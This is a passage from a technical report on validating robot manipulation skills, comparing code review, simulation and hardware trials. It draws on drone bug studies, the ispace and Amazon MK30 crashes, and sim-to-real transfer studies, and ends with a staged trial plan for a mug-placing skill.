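One bug can appear in several rows, but at least 183 of the 228 bugs (80%) required no special hardware, simultaneous events or particular environment. Configuration mattered more than realism. Over a third of the bugs appeared only under certain settings, so even a very realistic simulator would miss them if it always ran the default settings.

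Some of the bugs were simple to trigger. One copter would not arm (enable its motors) if it had earlier received the arm command twice, so the sequence arm, arm, disarm, arm exposes the fault. In another case, a programmer had left out a `break` statement, so a command to release the parachute also started a motor test. Timperley and colleagues described three bugs, including these two, that a test tool they built could trigger and detect in simulation.

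Reproducing a known bug is easier than finding an unknown one because the tester already knows which commands to send. ArduPilot's developers were running simulated tests on every change by the time of the study, but those tests used one fixed starting point and a set sequence of commands. The records for many of the 228 bugs don't show whether a simulation or a real flight revealed them. Simple bugs may also be overrepresented because users can report them more easily.

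A later paper, *A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, examined bug reports for ArduPilot and PX4 and found that mishandled sensor readings were the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. It also simulated sensor bugs and found that the reports understated both how often these bugs occurred and how much harm they did. The 80% figure probably applies even less well to a skill such as place_mug, because place_mug depends on contact from the grasp to the release, while a drone in flight touches nothing.

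*The virtual lands of Oz* (Robert, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2020) avoids the problem of starting from known bugs by comparing simulation tests of the farm weeding robot Oz with its industrial field tests. Although the simulated physics was crude, the simulation revealed most of the software issues found in the field, including the one that caused the majority of failures. It also revealed an issue that the field tests had missed, which the manufacturer confirmed, according to LAAS-CNRS. But simulation could produce failures that would not happen on the real robot, so requiring software to pass it before deployment would block some sound software.

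Some simulated robot tests pass once and fail the next time with the same inputs. *Testing a non-deterministic robot in simulation* attributes this to variation in the robot's control software and the simulator, and examines how many repeats it takes to trigger a fault. Repeating a seed in such a simulator provides some new information, unlike in a deterministic one, but it doesn't test the skill in a new situation.

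More recent studies look for failures that nobody has seen yet. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) used a search program to generate difficult obstacle courses for ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot, and uncovered failures that manual testing often missed. Fewer studies examine what physical trials add. Of the 59 papers on test environments that Chur and colleagues reviewed, 43 concerned simulation and 13 the real world.

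### Why developers skip simulation

*A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers in November 2019. Of these, 69 had used simulation for testing, but 28 had decided against using a simulator on at least one project. Fifteen of the 28 cited a lack of time or resources, and fifteen found simulation too unrealistic. Six lacked the expertise, and four had no simulator for their robot.

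One developer complained about realism because their vehicle model had no tyres, so it behaved wrongly in fast corners. Others had to build scenes and robot models by hand, and found simulating several cameras at full resolution too slow to be practical. Some got different results from the same starting conditions, which made it hard to tell whether a fix had worked.

A deployment gate needs tests that run without supervision. Of the 69 developers who tested in simulation, 42 had tried to automate the tests, and 33 of those had difficulty. One had to connect a physical display to a server before the simulator would run properly. Another used a separate program to click the simulator's buttons.

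Afzal and colleagues recruited volunteers through robotics forums, social media and mailing lists. Everyone who finished the survey had used a simulator, so the results leave out developers who had never tried one. Simulators have improved since 2019, and coding agents can now do some of the tedious work, but a team that adds a simulation gate should still budget for maintaining it.

### Faults in generated code for ABB robots

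*Automating Flexible Manufacturing* (Zhou, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, describes an agent that did much of this work. The agent used a language model to write programs in RAPID, the language of ABB's industrial robots (not the demonstration-based system of the same name). It uploaded each program to RobotStudio, ABB's simulator, ran it, read the error messages and revised the code.

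Zhou also tested checks that don't run the program. All 21 programs that the model wrote with access to manuals and example code passed a static check for structural faults, such as a procedure with no end marker. A model reviewer then flagged 4 of the 10 programs from the full system for faults such as ignoring a tool the user had named. The simulator exposed different faults.

| Fault | What happened in RobotStudio | Repair |
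|---|---|---|
| Wrist singularity | The controller stopped a drawing task because the wrist was close to a singularity | Raise the drawing plane by 200 mm |
| Joint limit | Attempts to repair the singularity pushed the fourth joint past its 160° limit | Undo those changes |
| Leftover position | A failed run left that joint at 159.4°, and the next program failed from there | Start by moving to the home position |
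| Arc too long | One command requested an arc of more than 240°, the language's limit | Split it into quarter circles |
| Release height | The suction cup did not release a tall box | Raise the release point by 100 mm |
| Conveyor overload | The program requested six boxes at once, but the conveyor held about four | Request one box at a time |

At a wrist singularity, two of the wrist's axes line up, and a small movement of the hand may require the joints to turn very fast. A reviewer can't usually see this in a list of target positions. A simulator with the correct arm dimensions computes the joint angles and reports the problem. A static tool could check the arc limit without simulation by calculating the angle from the points in the code.

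The release fault came from an assumption about the height of the box. The original program released a 100 mm box with the suction cup 140 mm above the pallet, which left 40 mm of clearance. For a 200 mm box, the same point is 60 mm below the top, so the simulated cup ended up inside the box and did not release it. The code was valid and the arm could reach the target, so to catch the fault, a reviewer would have had to know that the 40 mm offset depended on the box being short. Line 10 of place_mug has the same weakness, because its 0.05 is correct only for a particular grip height.

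The simulator exposed a real mistake through a physically impossible symptom, a suction cup entering a solid box. A real arm holding the tall box by its top would probably press the box into the pallet. The simulated release also worked in one run at the original height but failed in others. A developer who treated this as a simulator glitch and forced the release would have left the wrong height in the program.

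Feedback from earlier runs seemed to help the agent with similar tasks. The first task took six attempts, but a five-box pyramid and a 14-box pyramid each took one. The same 14-box pyramid on the other pallet took eight attempts because the arm reached a joint limit that the agent had not encountered before. When boxes piled up on the conveyor, the agent adjusted their placement and timing instead of addressing the pile-up, because it had looked only at the final scene.

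Zhou reports review and simulation results for separate sets of tasks, so the thesis doesn't show how many programs passed review and then failed in the simulator. No program ran on a physical robot, so it is unknown whether those that passed would have worked on one.

### The crater rim on ispace's landing route

In April 2023, a lander from the Japanese company ispace crashed on the Moon after its software miscalculated its altitude. ispace (2023) traced the problem to a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater. As the lander passed over the cliff, the measured altitude rose sharply and no longer matched the software's estimate. A filter classified the measurement as a sensor fault, and the software rejected the sensor's readings from then on. Gizmodo reported that the estimate fell to about zero while the lander was still roughly 5 km up. The lander slowed, ran out of fuel and fell.

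ispace had run numerous simulations of its moon landing. But it had changed the landing site after completing the critical design review in February 2021. The new destination was Atlas, a crater more than 80 km wide, according to Deccan Herald's *Software glitch led to Japanese moon lander crash, finds investigation*. ispace concluded that the simulations did not adequately include the terrain on the route, so simulating the old route more often would not have revealed the problem.

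Code review alone would probably have missed the defect too. The filter was deliberate and looked sensible, since it protected the lander from a broken altitude sensor. A reviewer would see its weakness only by comparing the largest permitted discrepancy with the heights along the new route, which requires a terrain map but no detailed physics. The best opportunity to catch the defect was a review of everything that the change of site affected.

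A household robot could fail in the same way. Suppose place_mug discards any measured shelf height more than 10 cm from the stored height, and the owner raises the shelf by 20 cm. The robot would discard the correct measurement and aim for the old height.

### The MK30 drones that shut down in flight

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone cut power to its six propellers 217 feet (66 m) above a test range in Oregon and fell. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet (56 m). The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, according to a copy of the accident record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The record lists no injuries.

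The wrong readings came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers, according to Bloomberg's account of NTSB documents in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Bloomberg attributes the readings to rain, which confused the sensors more easily after the update, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

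Amazon was flying the drones to test the software upgrade. A search found no public account of the simulated tests the upgrade had passed beforehand, so it is unclear whether any included a false ground reading in mid-air.

Code review had a better chance of catching this defect than it did in ispace's case. The earlier MK27 drone had metal prongs, called squat switches, that the ground pressed in on landing. Its software confirmed a landing only when two of three sensors agreed, according to a Bloomberg source cited in Futurism's *Droning On*. The MK30 has no such switches. A reviewer could have asked what the software would do if the lidar detected the ground while the drone was still 60 m up, even without being able to predict how lidar behaves in rain.

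A tester can answer that question in simulation by feeding the landing software a false ground reading during flight and checking whether the propellers keep turning. The test doesn't need a model of rain or laser light, because it would expose the missing safeguard whatever had caused the reading.

Checking each sensor against another source is sensible, but it can lead the software to reject a correct reading, as a similar check in ispace's filter did. The rule therefore needs at least two tests. For place_mug, one would simulate a false contact reading while the mug is still 30 cm above the shelf and check that the gripper stays closed. The other would put the shelf higher than its stored height and check that the arm stops on contact instead of pushing down.

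The MK30 crashes happened on a test range, so the hardware trial exposed the fault before customers depended on the update. Because a software fault can affect several robots at once, a spare drone with the same software offered no protection.

### Defects by type of check

The table compares code review, simulation and hardware trials. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, not measured detection rates.

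| Defect | Code review | Simulation | Hardware trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding fault in normal operation | Often finds it | Usually finds it | Usually finds it |
| Wrong frame or unit | Finds it if the reviewer traces the number | Usually finds it if the judge checks the final position | Usually finds it, perhaps through a collision |
| Fault in one configuration | Finds it if the reviewer knows the settings | Finds it if the tests use that configuration | Seldom finds it, because time allows few configurations |
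| Singularity or joint limit | Seldom finds it | Usually finds it with an accurate arm model | Finds it for the positions tried |
| Wrong assumption about object size | Finds it if the constant has a stated source | Finds it if sizes vary between runs | Finds it if someone brings the unusual object |
| Missing timeout or safety stop | Often finds it by reading against the contract | Needs an injected fault | Finds it only if something goes wrong |
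| Poor response to a false sensor reading | Can reveal a missing cross-check | Needs an injected reading | Finds it only if the reading occurs |
| Slipping or unexpected friction | Can't judge it | Finds some cases | Finds it for the objects tried |
| Fault tied to particular hardware | Seldom finds it | Usually misses it | Usually finds it |
| Situation that nobody considered | Seldom finds it | Usually misses it | Finds it if the trial includes the situation |

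Whether simulation reveals a defect also depends on which fault the tester injects. In Dan's experiment, the missing speed cap had an effect only when there was also a steering fault. It then raised the number of failed missions from 6 to 16 out of 21.

### When both gates miss the same defects

Suppose 200 of 1,000 candidate skills are defective. Code review catches 60% of the defective skills, which leaves 80. Simulation catches 70% of those 80, which leaves 24. If neither step rejects a sound skill, the library receives 24 defective skills and 800 sound ones, so 2.9% of the skills it receives are defective. All figures in this example are illustrative.

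If simulation catches only 20% of the defects that review missed, 64 defective skills enter the library and the defective share rises to 7.4%. Without simulation the share would be 9.1%, so a 20% catch rate lowers it only slightly.

A team could overlook this if it measured each gate separately. Suppose it runs all 200 defective skills through the simulator, which catches 136 of them, or 68%. If the two gates miss defects independently, simulation also catches 68% of the 80 that review missed, and about 3.1% of the skills in the library are defective. But the 136 might instead consist of the 120 that review catches and 16 others. The simulator would still catch 68% of all the defective skills, but 7.4% of the skills in the library would be defective.

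Code review and simulation can miss the same defects when both rely on the same wrong information, such as an incorrect weight for the mug. In ispace's case, a reviewer working from the original route would have missed the crater rim, as the simulations did.

Review and simulation can miss the same defects even without sharing a mistake, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half the defects are easy and each gate catches 95% of them, while review catches 25% of the hard ones and simulation catches 45%. Suppose also that the gates work independently on defects of each kind. Overall, review catches 60% of defects and simulation 70%. But most of the defects that get past review are hard, so simulation catches only about 48% of those. The defective share of the library is then 4.9%, rather than the 2.9% it would be if simulation caught 70% of the defects that got past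 review.

Simulation can also do better on the defects that get past review than its overall score suggests. This happens if most of those defects are like joint-limit violations, which are hard to see in code but easy to detect in a simulator. A missing timeout, by contrast, is easier to notice in code than in ordinary simulated runs. A team can make this better result more likely by aiming its simulated tests at the questions that reviewers could not answer from the code.

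A team can measure the overlap by planting defects in sound skills and running every altered skill through both review and simulation, even if review rejects it. The estimate will be rough unless there are many planted defects. If review misses 8 of 20 and simulation catches 6 of those 8, the 95% confidence interval for the simulator's detection rate on defects that review misses is 35% to 97%. Over that range, if review still misses 80 defective skills among the 1,000 candidates above, between 0.3% and 6.1% of the skills in the library would be defective.

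## Measuring the gap between simulation and the physical robot

Planted defects show how well a simulated test finds faults that the simulator can reproduce, but not whether a skill that passes the test will work on the physical robot. To find that out, a team has to run the same skill in simulation and on the robot and compare the results. Li and colleagues note in their survey that researchers rarely check whether each skill that passes in simulation also works on the robot, so the direct evidence comes from a few studies, most with about ten physical trials per task.

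### Where the gap comes from

The table lists seven sources of the sim-to-real gap and a way that each could affect place_mug. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Source | What a simulator may assume | What could happen to place_mug |
|---|---|---|
| Contact and friction | Rigid surfaces with one friction value | A wet handle lowers the friction coefficient to 0.25, and the mug slips out of a 5 N grip |
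| Actuator dynamics | Motors that reach every commanded position | The arm sags by 5 mm under the mug, which touches the shelf early |
| Sensor noise and appearance | Clean images and exact depth | Light reflects off the glaze, and the software places the handle 1 cm from its true position |
| Delay | Commands that take effect at once | After the contact signal, the arm keeps descending for 0.1 s, or 1 cm at 0.1 m/s |
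| Calibration | A camera in exactly the recorded position | A camera turned by 1° shifts the apparent edge of a shelf 0.8 m away by about 1.4 cm |
| Wear | A new robot | Smooth fingertips grip less well, and play in the gears lets the hand wobble |
| People | An empty room | Someone takes the mug after the camera has located it |

Errors that are harmless on their own can together make a skill fail. Suppose the skill aims to leave 4 cm between the mug's base and the front edge, which is 2 cm more than the contract requires. A calibration error of 1.4 cm would still leave enough room, and so would a 1 cm error in locating the handle. If both errors push the mug towards the edge, the gap shrinks to 1.6 cm, which breaks the contract. Simulated tests that introduce one error at a time would miss this failure.

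Some causes of the gap matter only on a particular robot. In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) developed programs in simulation and ran them on four physical robots. The three with fixed bases succeeded in 210 of 240 trials. The fourth, a Unitree G1 humanoid, succeeded in 13 of 40 (32.5%), compared with 84% in simulation on the same four tasks. The simulation held the G1's lower body still, but the real robot's body shifted whenever its arms moved, and the programs didn't correct for this. Extra simulation runs with different friction values or object positions would not have exposed the problem.

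### Fitting and randomizing the simulator

Developers can narrow the gap with system identification, which adjusts the simulator until it reproduces recordings from the real robot. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, used it to build SIMPLER, a set of simulated test environments for two common robot setups. They took the commands from recorded demonstrations, sent them to the simulated arm, and compared the paths of the two hands. If the real hand is at position xₜ at step t and the simulated hand is at x′ₜ, the average position error over T steps is

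L = (1/T) Σ ‖xₜ − x′ₜ‖.

They added a similar term for rotation. A search program then adjusted the simulated controller's stiffness and damping to minimize the total error.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) reports that behaviours transferred reliably from a model in the MuJoCo physics engine to the physical robot, with no further training on the robot, and credits extensive system identification for this. The team first trained the behaviours in another simulator, IsaacLab, and then transferred them to the MuJoCo model, so it had to check only one simulator against the hardware.

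System identification can only recover properties that affect the recordings. For example, a successful lift with a 5 N grip doesn't show how close the mug came to slipping, because a friction coefficient of 0.4 would produce the same recording as one of 0.8. A search over stiffness and damping also can't reproduce an effect that the model leaves out, such as the G1's shifting body. The fit describes the robot only as it was on the day of the recording.

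With domain randomization, the developer instead varies uncertain properties, such as the friction coefficient, within a range. A skill that works across the whole range is more likely to work at the true value. In one RESET task, a robot passed a mug from one hand to the other and put it in a box. When the team tripled the mass in simulation, a program developed with a single mass succeeded in 10% of runs, while one developed with randomized masses succeeded in 100%.

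The same remedy failed on a drawer with triple the mass, where success stayed at 0%. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a large change requires a different way of making contact, which varying the parameters doesn't produce. Randomization also covers only the properties the developer lists, and only within the chosen ranges. For learned policies, He and colleagues argue that heavy randomization of lighting and texture can use up training that would be better devoted to manipulation.

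### Programs tested in both places

A skill that succeeds in simulation can fail completely on the physical robot. In *DrEureka* (2024), an early project that used a language model to set up simulated training, one policy learned to walk in simulation but didn't make the real robot move.

More recent studies report results for programs on specific tasks. *ReSkill* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent to write and repair programs for eight tabletop tasks. The team recorded one human-controlled demonstration of each task and rebuilt the scene in MuJoCo, where the agent developed its program. The team then froze the program and ran it on a physical robot. A trial failed if a person had to intervene or it took more than 120 s.

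| Task | Successes in the rebuilt scene (of 10) | Successes on the robot (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple into bowl | 10 | 9 |
| Cup into box | 10 | 9 |
| Spoon onto plate | 10 | 8 |
| One cup into another | 10 | 8 |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 9 |
| Block into bowl | 10 | 9 |
| Sort a block with two arms | 7 | 6 |
| Sweep a block into a dustpan | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 72 of 80 | 62 of 80 |

Success was lower on the physical robot than in simulation for all eight tasks. A drop from ten successes to nine on one task could easily be chance, but a drop on all eight would happen less than once in 256 times if the tasks were equally hard in both settings. Sweeping and two-armed sorting were the hardest tasks both in simulation and on the robot.

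Sun and colleagues sorted the 18 failures on the robot by the earliest step that went wrong. Six began with perception errors caused by reflections or overlapping objects. Eight happened during contact, mostly when the brush lost the block or the block slipped while passing between the arms. In the other four, sensing errors caused the program to register a step as complete too early or too late. Better friction values might have helped with some of the eight contact failures, but probably not with the other ten.

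ReSkill's stricter acceptance rule came from a separate set of ten simulated tasks. The agent developed each program on only eight similar layouts, and gains there repeatedly failed to carry over to the test layouts. For such tasks, a new version had to succeed more often on the test layouts and do no worse on a further set with different starting conditions. If two versions were within four successes of each other over 64 runs, each had to run at least twice more on the layouts where their results differed. Without a rule like this, part of an apparent sim-to-real gap may come from overfitting to the development layouts.

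In *Agentic RSR* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), one agent rebuilt each robot's workspace in MuJoCo from a video, and another wrote the control program. The second agent could use the objects' exact positions at first, then only simulated camera images, and finally only images from scenes with random changes to object positions, the camera and the robot's movements. Ten of 18 tasks succeeded in simulation, and eight of those also succeeded on the robot. None of the tasks that failed in simulation counted as a success on the robot.

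Eight successes out of ten has a wide exact 95% confidence interval, from about 44% to 97%. The result also depended on the agent as well as the code. During the physical runs, the agent could look again, retry or change its approach, and it had its notes from simulation. A fixed version of place_mug in a skill library would run without this help, so its transfer rate could be lower.

*EndoRSI* (Ng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a warning about testing a controller on old recordings, a weaker substitute for simulation. The study's coding agent had two sets of recordings, one of an endoscope steering towards a target and the other of an endoscope advancing through a model colon. The new task was to push the tip through a 10 mm hole in a silicone sheet. The agent wrote a controller that steered towards the hole and moved forward after four predictions in a row called for little bending. When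 the agent replayed the recordings, the controller tended to advance at appropriate moments.

On the physical robot, the controller completed none of 16 insertions, and the operator had to make an emergency stop every time. The tip lunged forward, typically within 0.15 s of the start. The 95% interval for the success rate is 0% to 19%.

The replay couldn't reveal the lunge because recorded images don't change in response to the controller. After a sudden forward movement, the next image still came from the original, gentler run. A program can also match a recording without any skill. Ng and colleagues found that simply repeating the previous recorded action, without using the images, gave a lower error than the policies that used them.

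If a team tested a new version of place_mug on old recordings, the recorded images would show the mug in the gripper even if the new version would have missed it. A physics simulator avoids this mistake because each action affects what happens next. The endoscopy result is therefore evidence against using replay as a deployment gate, but is less relevant to simulation.

### The same task in four simulators

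The choice of simulator also affects how well a skill transfers. In *HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents set up four tasks in each of four simulators and trained a policy in each by trial and error. The team then ran every policy ten times on a physical robot. Each cell below gives the success rate in simulation, then on the robot.

| Task | IsaacLab | ManiSkill | Genesis | MJLab |
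|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 89% / 50% | 94% / 60% | 94% / 60% | 22% / 10% |
| Put an object in a drawer | 94% / 60% | 65% / 40% | 78% / 40% | 12% / 0% |
| Lift a box with two arms | 100% / 80% | 100% / 80% | 94% / 80% | 100% / 20% |
| Grasp with a robot hand | 97% / 90% | 93% / 70% | 97% / 70% | 0% / 0% |

Eleven of the 16 policies succeeded in more than 88% of simulated runs, but the success rates of those eleven ranged from 20% to 90% on the robot. No policy did better on the robot than in simulation. These gaps remained even though the team used system identification and domain randomization.

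The box task is the clearest case. Policies from IsaacLab and MJLab both had perfect simulated scores, but IsaacLab's lifted the real box eight times out of ten and MJLab's only twice. If the two policies were equally good, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute MJLab's low simulated scores on the other tasks to trouble finding physical settings that kept the robot stable. Unsuitable settings may also explain why its box policy transferred badly.

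Each policy trained in its own simulator, so the table doesn't show how one finished skill would perform in all four simulators. A team could test this with place_mug. *SimEX* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to study adaptation without wearing out a robot. A coding agent develops its program in one simulator, and a second, independently built simulator stands in for the physical robot. The simulators have different contact solvers, objects and rendering, and the agent cannot inspect the second one's state or code.

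If place_mug passed in one simulator and failed in the other, its success would probably depend on some physical detail that the team should measure. Two passes would be more reassuring than one, but both simulators might leave out the same thing, such as a person reaching for the mug.

### Ranking skills and predicting their success

The case for simulation is stronger when a developer only needs to know which of several skills is better. SIMPLER aimed to rank policies in the same order as tests on the physical robot would, not to reproduce real success rates exactly. It compared several learned policies over about 1,500 runs and found a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. The simulated tests also reproduced how sensitive the policies were to changes in the environment.

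The usual measure of this relationship is the Pearson correlation coefficient. If sᵢ is policy i's success rate in simulation, Rᵢ is its success rate on the robot, and s̄ and R̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²).

The value is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if they show no linear trend.

Li and colleagues point out two problems with r. It can be below 1 even when the simulator ranks every policy correctly, if the relationship between simulated and real success rates is curved. Chance differences between trials can also change r a lot when all the policies have similar real success rates.

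They therefore added a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies, the violation Vᵢⱼ is |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulation puts them in the wrong order and 0 if it puts them in the right order. The measure takes each policy's worst violation and averages these over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ.

Zero is the best possible value. A wrong order costs little if the two policies perform almost equally well on the robot.

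Suppose a team has four versions of place_mug, with these illustrative results.

| Version | Simulation | Robot | Error in the simulated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| B | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| C | 85% | 50% | 35 points |
| D | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

The order is correct, so the MMRV is 0. The points also lie on a straight line, so r is 1. Yet every simulated success rate is wrong by at least 25 percentage points. A developer who used the simulation to choose a version would correctly pick A. A gate that required 80% success in simulation would admit all four versions, although none reaches 80% on the robot.

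Suppose version C had scored 92% in simulation, above B. B and C differ by 10 points on the robot, so each has a worst violation of 10 points, while A and D have none. The MMRV is then (0 + 10 + 10 + 0)/4, or 5 points, and r falls to 0.85. If B and C had differed by only one point on the robot, the MMRV would be half a point, since choosing the wrong one would hardly matter.

A good ranking record applies only to the policies and simulator that produced it. Scores from different simulators may not be comparable. The HARBOR box policy that scored 100% in MJLab succeeded on the robot a quarter as often as the one that scored 94% in Genesis. SIMPLER compared whole policies, which can differ widely, whereas two versions of place_mug may differ by one line of code. Ranking such similar versions correctly requires a more accurate simulator.

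### Correcting simulated results with physical trials

If a team can run a skill thousands of times in simulation but only a few dozen times on the robot, it can use the physical trials to correct the simulated success rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this called SureSim.

The team first draws a large number M of starting conditions and runs the skill from all of them in simulation. It then picks n of them at random and sets up the same conditions for the physical robot. Let fᵢ be the result in simulation and Yᵢ the result on the robot, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The estimated real success rate is

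(1/M) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ).

The first sum covers all the simulated runs. The second covers only the pairs and measures how far the simulation is off on average.

For example, place_mug might succeed in 92% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 40 paired trials, it succeeds 36 times in simulation and 30 times on the robot. The correction is (30 − 36)/40, or −15 percentage points, so the estimated success rate on the robot is 77%. The 40 physical trials alone would give 75%.

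How much the simulation helps depends on whether the simulated and physical results agree for the same starting condition. The next table shows two ways of getting the same totals. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

| Paired results (illustrative) | Both succeed | Only simulation succeeds | Only robot succeeds | Both fail | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
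| Simulation often predicts the robot's result | 30 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 5.7 points |
| Results are unrelated | 27 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 8.4 points |

Without simulation, the standard error from 40 physical trials is 6.8 points. In the first row, the combined estimate is about as precise as 57 physical trials would be without simulation. In the second, the team would have gotten a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulation. This is why the trials have to be paired. Two separate success rates, such as ReSkill's 72 of 80 and 62 of 80, don't show whether the same starting conditions failed both in simulation and on the physical robot.

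Badithela and colleagues use a method that gives valid confidence intervals even for small numbers of trials. The intervals remain valid if the simulator is inaccurate, but they become wider. They also offer a cautious version of the method that reserves a quarter of the permitted error for an interval based on physical trials alone.

The method assumes that the starting conditions are drawn independently from the conditions in which the skill will be used, and that the physical trials are a random selection of those starting conditions. If an operator skips the high shelf because it is awkward to reach, the correction may be too small. The method also requires the team to recreate each physical setup in the simulator and score both runs by the same standard.

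In experiments with two kinds of learned policy, SureSim needed 20–25% fewer physical trials to reach similar precision. That would reduce 50 trials to about 38 to 40, which is worthwhile, but most of the testing would still happen on the robot. Badithela and colleagues also include an example in which the gap was too large for simulation to help.

### Checking a reconstructed scene

Pairing trials requires a simulated copy of the real workspace, and agents can now build one from a video or a single demonstration. A copy that looks right may still be too inaccurate for the task. Agentic RSR accepted a scene only if its average depth error was below 15 cm and its colours were close enough to the video. All 18 scenes built with Claude Opus 5.5 passed, with an average error of 8 cm. The average covers whole images, so the error around the objects may be smaller. The depth check is still weak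 for place_mug, which has a 2 cm margin. The reference depths were also estimated from the same video rather than measured independently. Separate tests checked whether objects came to rest and whether the robot could grasp them, but the agent only guessed at properties such as mass.

To check the rebuilt scene, RESET replays the joint and gripper commands recorded in a successful demonstration and tests whether the simulated gripper picks up the same objects. If the simulated table is too low, the fingers may close above an apple and fail to pick it up. RESET also compares the outlines of the simulated objects with those in the camera images.

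Sun and colleagues tested this check by taking skills that worked in correct scenes, covering six tasks, and running them in scenes with deliberate errors. They counted a skill as broken if it succeeded in at most half of its runs.

| Error in the scene | Cases in which the skill broke | Broken cases that the check flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Objects 10–20% too small | 1 of 12 | 1 of 1 |
| Objects 10–20% too large | 12 of 18 | 9 of 12 |
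| Table 2 cm too low | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| Camera shifted | 0 of 6 | None broke |
| Friction at 30% of the correct value | 0 of 6 | None broke |
| Mass at three times the correct value | 2 of 6 | 0 of 2 |

The check flagged 13 of the 16 geometric errors that broke a skill and flagged no correct scenes. It missed both harmful mass errors because a wrong mass barely changes the replay or the outlines.

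These errors made working skills look broken, so a gate would reject them. Simulation errors can also make a faulty skill look sound. In a cup-stacking task, the agent's first program released the cup at the wrong height. In a scene with the table 2 cm too low, that height happened to be right, so the program succeeded in 98% of runs and the agent found nothing to repair. In the correct scene, the final programs from three separate attempts succeeded only 18–20% of the time. place_mug has the same kind of fault on line 10, and a small error in the simulated shelf could hide it.

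Developing a skill in an inaccurate scene often still worked. Programs for the mug-and-box task reached 100% success in the correct scene after the agent developed them in any of three faulty ones. Many of the agent's repairs made the program use camera data instead of fixed heights, and those repairs also worked in the correct scene. So an imperfect scene may be good enough for improving place_mug, even if the skill's success rate there can't be trusted.

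RESET also provides rare trial-by-trial evidence. After each physical run on two of the robots, the team recreated the actual starting positions in simulation and ran the same program. Over 80 trials on each robot, the simulated and real results matched 95% of the time on the first and 90% on the second. Always predicting success would have been right 91% of the time on the first robot, which succeeded in 73 trials, but only 76% of the time on the second, which succeeded in 61, so the simulation added much more information on the second robot.

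Some researchers now test policies in learned world models, which predict the next video frames from the current image and the robot's actions. A developer can start a scene from text, an image or a video instead of building every object and choosing its physical properties. Badithela and colleagues report growing evidence that these models and physics simulators track real performance well on average across many tasks. They also warn that video models can show made-up events and have difficulty reproducing real dynamics. For instance, a model might show the mug rising with the gripper after the fingers have missed the handle. A video also doesn't record exact positions or contact forces, so a vision-language model would probably have to judge the test, and its mistakes would add to those in the video.

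## First runs on the robot and the decision to release

Success rates often drop when a skill moves from simulation to hardware, so a team should plan for some of the first physical runs to fail. Li and colleagues mention an evaluation in which a language model directly controlled a robot's hand. The researchers halted the physical tests after unsafe movements damaged the hardware. Staged trials can't rule out such movements, but they make it more likely that the first one happens slowly, with nothing breakable in reach.

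### The order of the trials

A new skill should first move without touching anything, then make slow and gentle contact, then handle a dummy object, then the real object, and finally run in its normal surroundings. Until the final stage, people stay out of the workspace or behind a fence. An operator keeps a hand on the emergency stop throughout. Each stage should differ as little as possible from the one before. If a team doubles the speed and swaps a plastic mug for a ceramic one on the same day, it won't know which change caused a slip.

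Before the skill runs at all, the operator should press the emergency stop while a simple test program moves the arm, and measure how far the arm travels. If the arm moves at speed v, reacts after time t and brakes at rate a, its stopping distance is

s = v·t + v² / 2a.

With a reaction time of 0.1 s and braking at 2 m/s² (illustrative values), the arm travels 8 cm before stopping from 0.4 m/s, but only about 1.3 cm from 0.1 m/s. Its kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at a quarter of the speed it has a sixteenth of the energy.

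The operator's reaction time matters more. An operator who needs a second to notice a problem and press the button lets the arm travel another 40 cm at 0.4 m/s, or 10 cm at 0.1 m/s. Operators can therefore prevent many accidents in the slow stages but few at full speed, where prevention depends mostly on automatic limits. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has long capped the speed at 250 mm/s when a person drives the robot manually in reduced-speed mode.

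*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes similar precautions for DroneServer, software through which language models command drones. The physical drones flew in netted cages while a safety pilot held a radio override. In the outdoor cage, the team set the software boundary just inside the net, so a drone that crossed it would hit netting instead of a person. They also triggered the radio emergency stop on their aircraft to check that it worked. Because there were few physical flights, they reported each one individually and did not calculate success rates from them.

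### A trial plan for place_mug

All the numbers in this plan are illustrative.

| Stage | Set-up | Runs | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and limits | A test program, not the skill, tries to exceed each limit | 3 per limit | The arm stops every time, within 8 cm at 0.4 m/s |
| Dry run | No mug and no shelf board; software supplies a fixed mug position and a successful grasp; 0.1 m/s | 6 | The hand stays within 1 cm of the simulated path, and the log is complete |
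| First contact | Foam block the size of a mug; 0.1 m/s; force limit lowered to 10 N | 9 | No limit trips, and the gripper opens only after the block touches the shelf |
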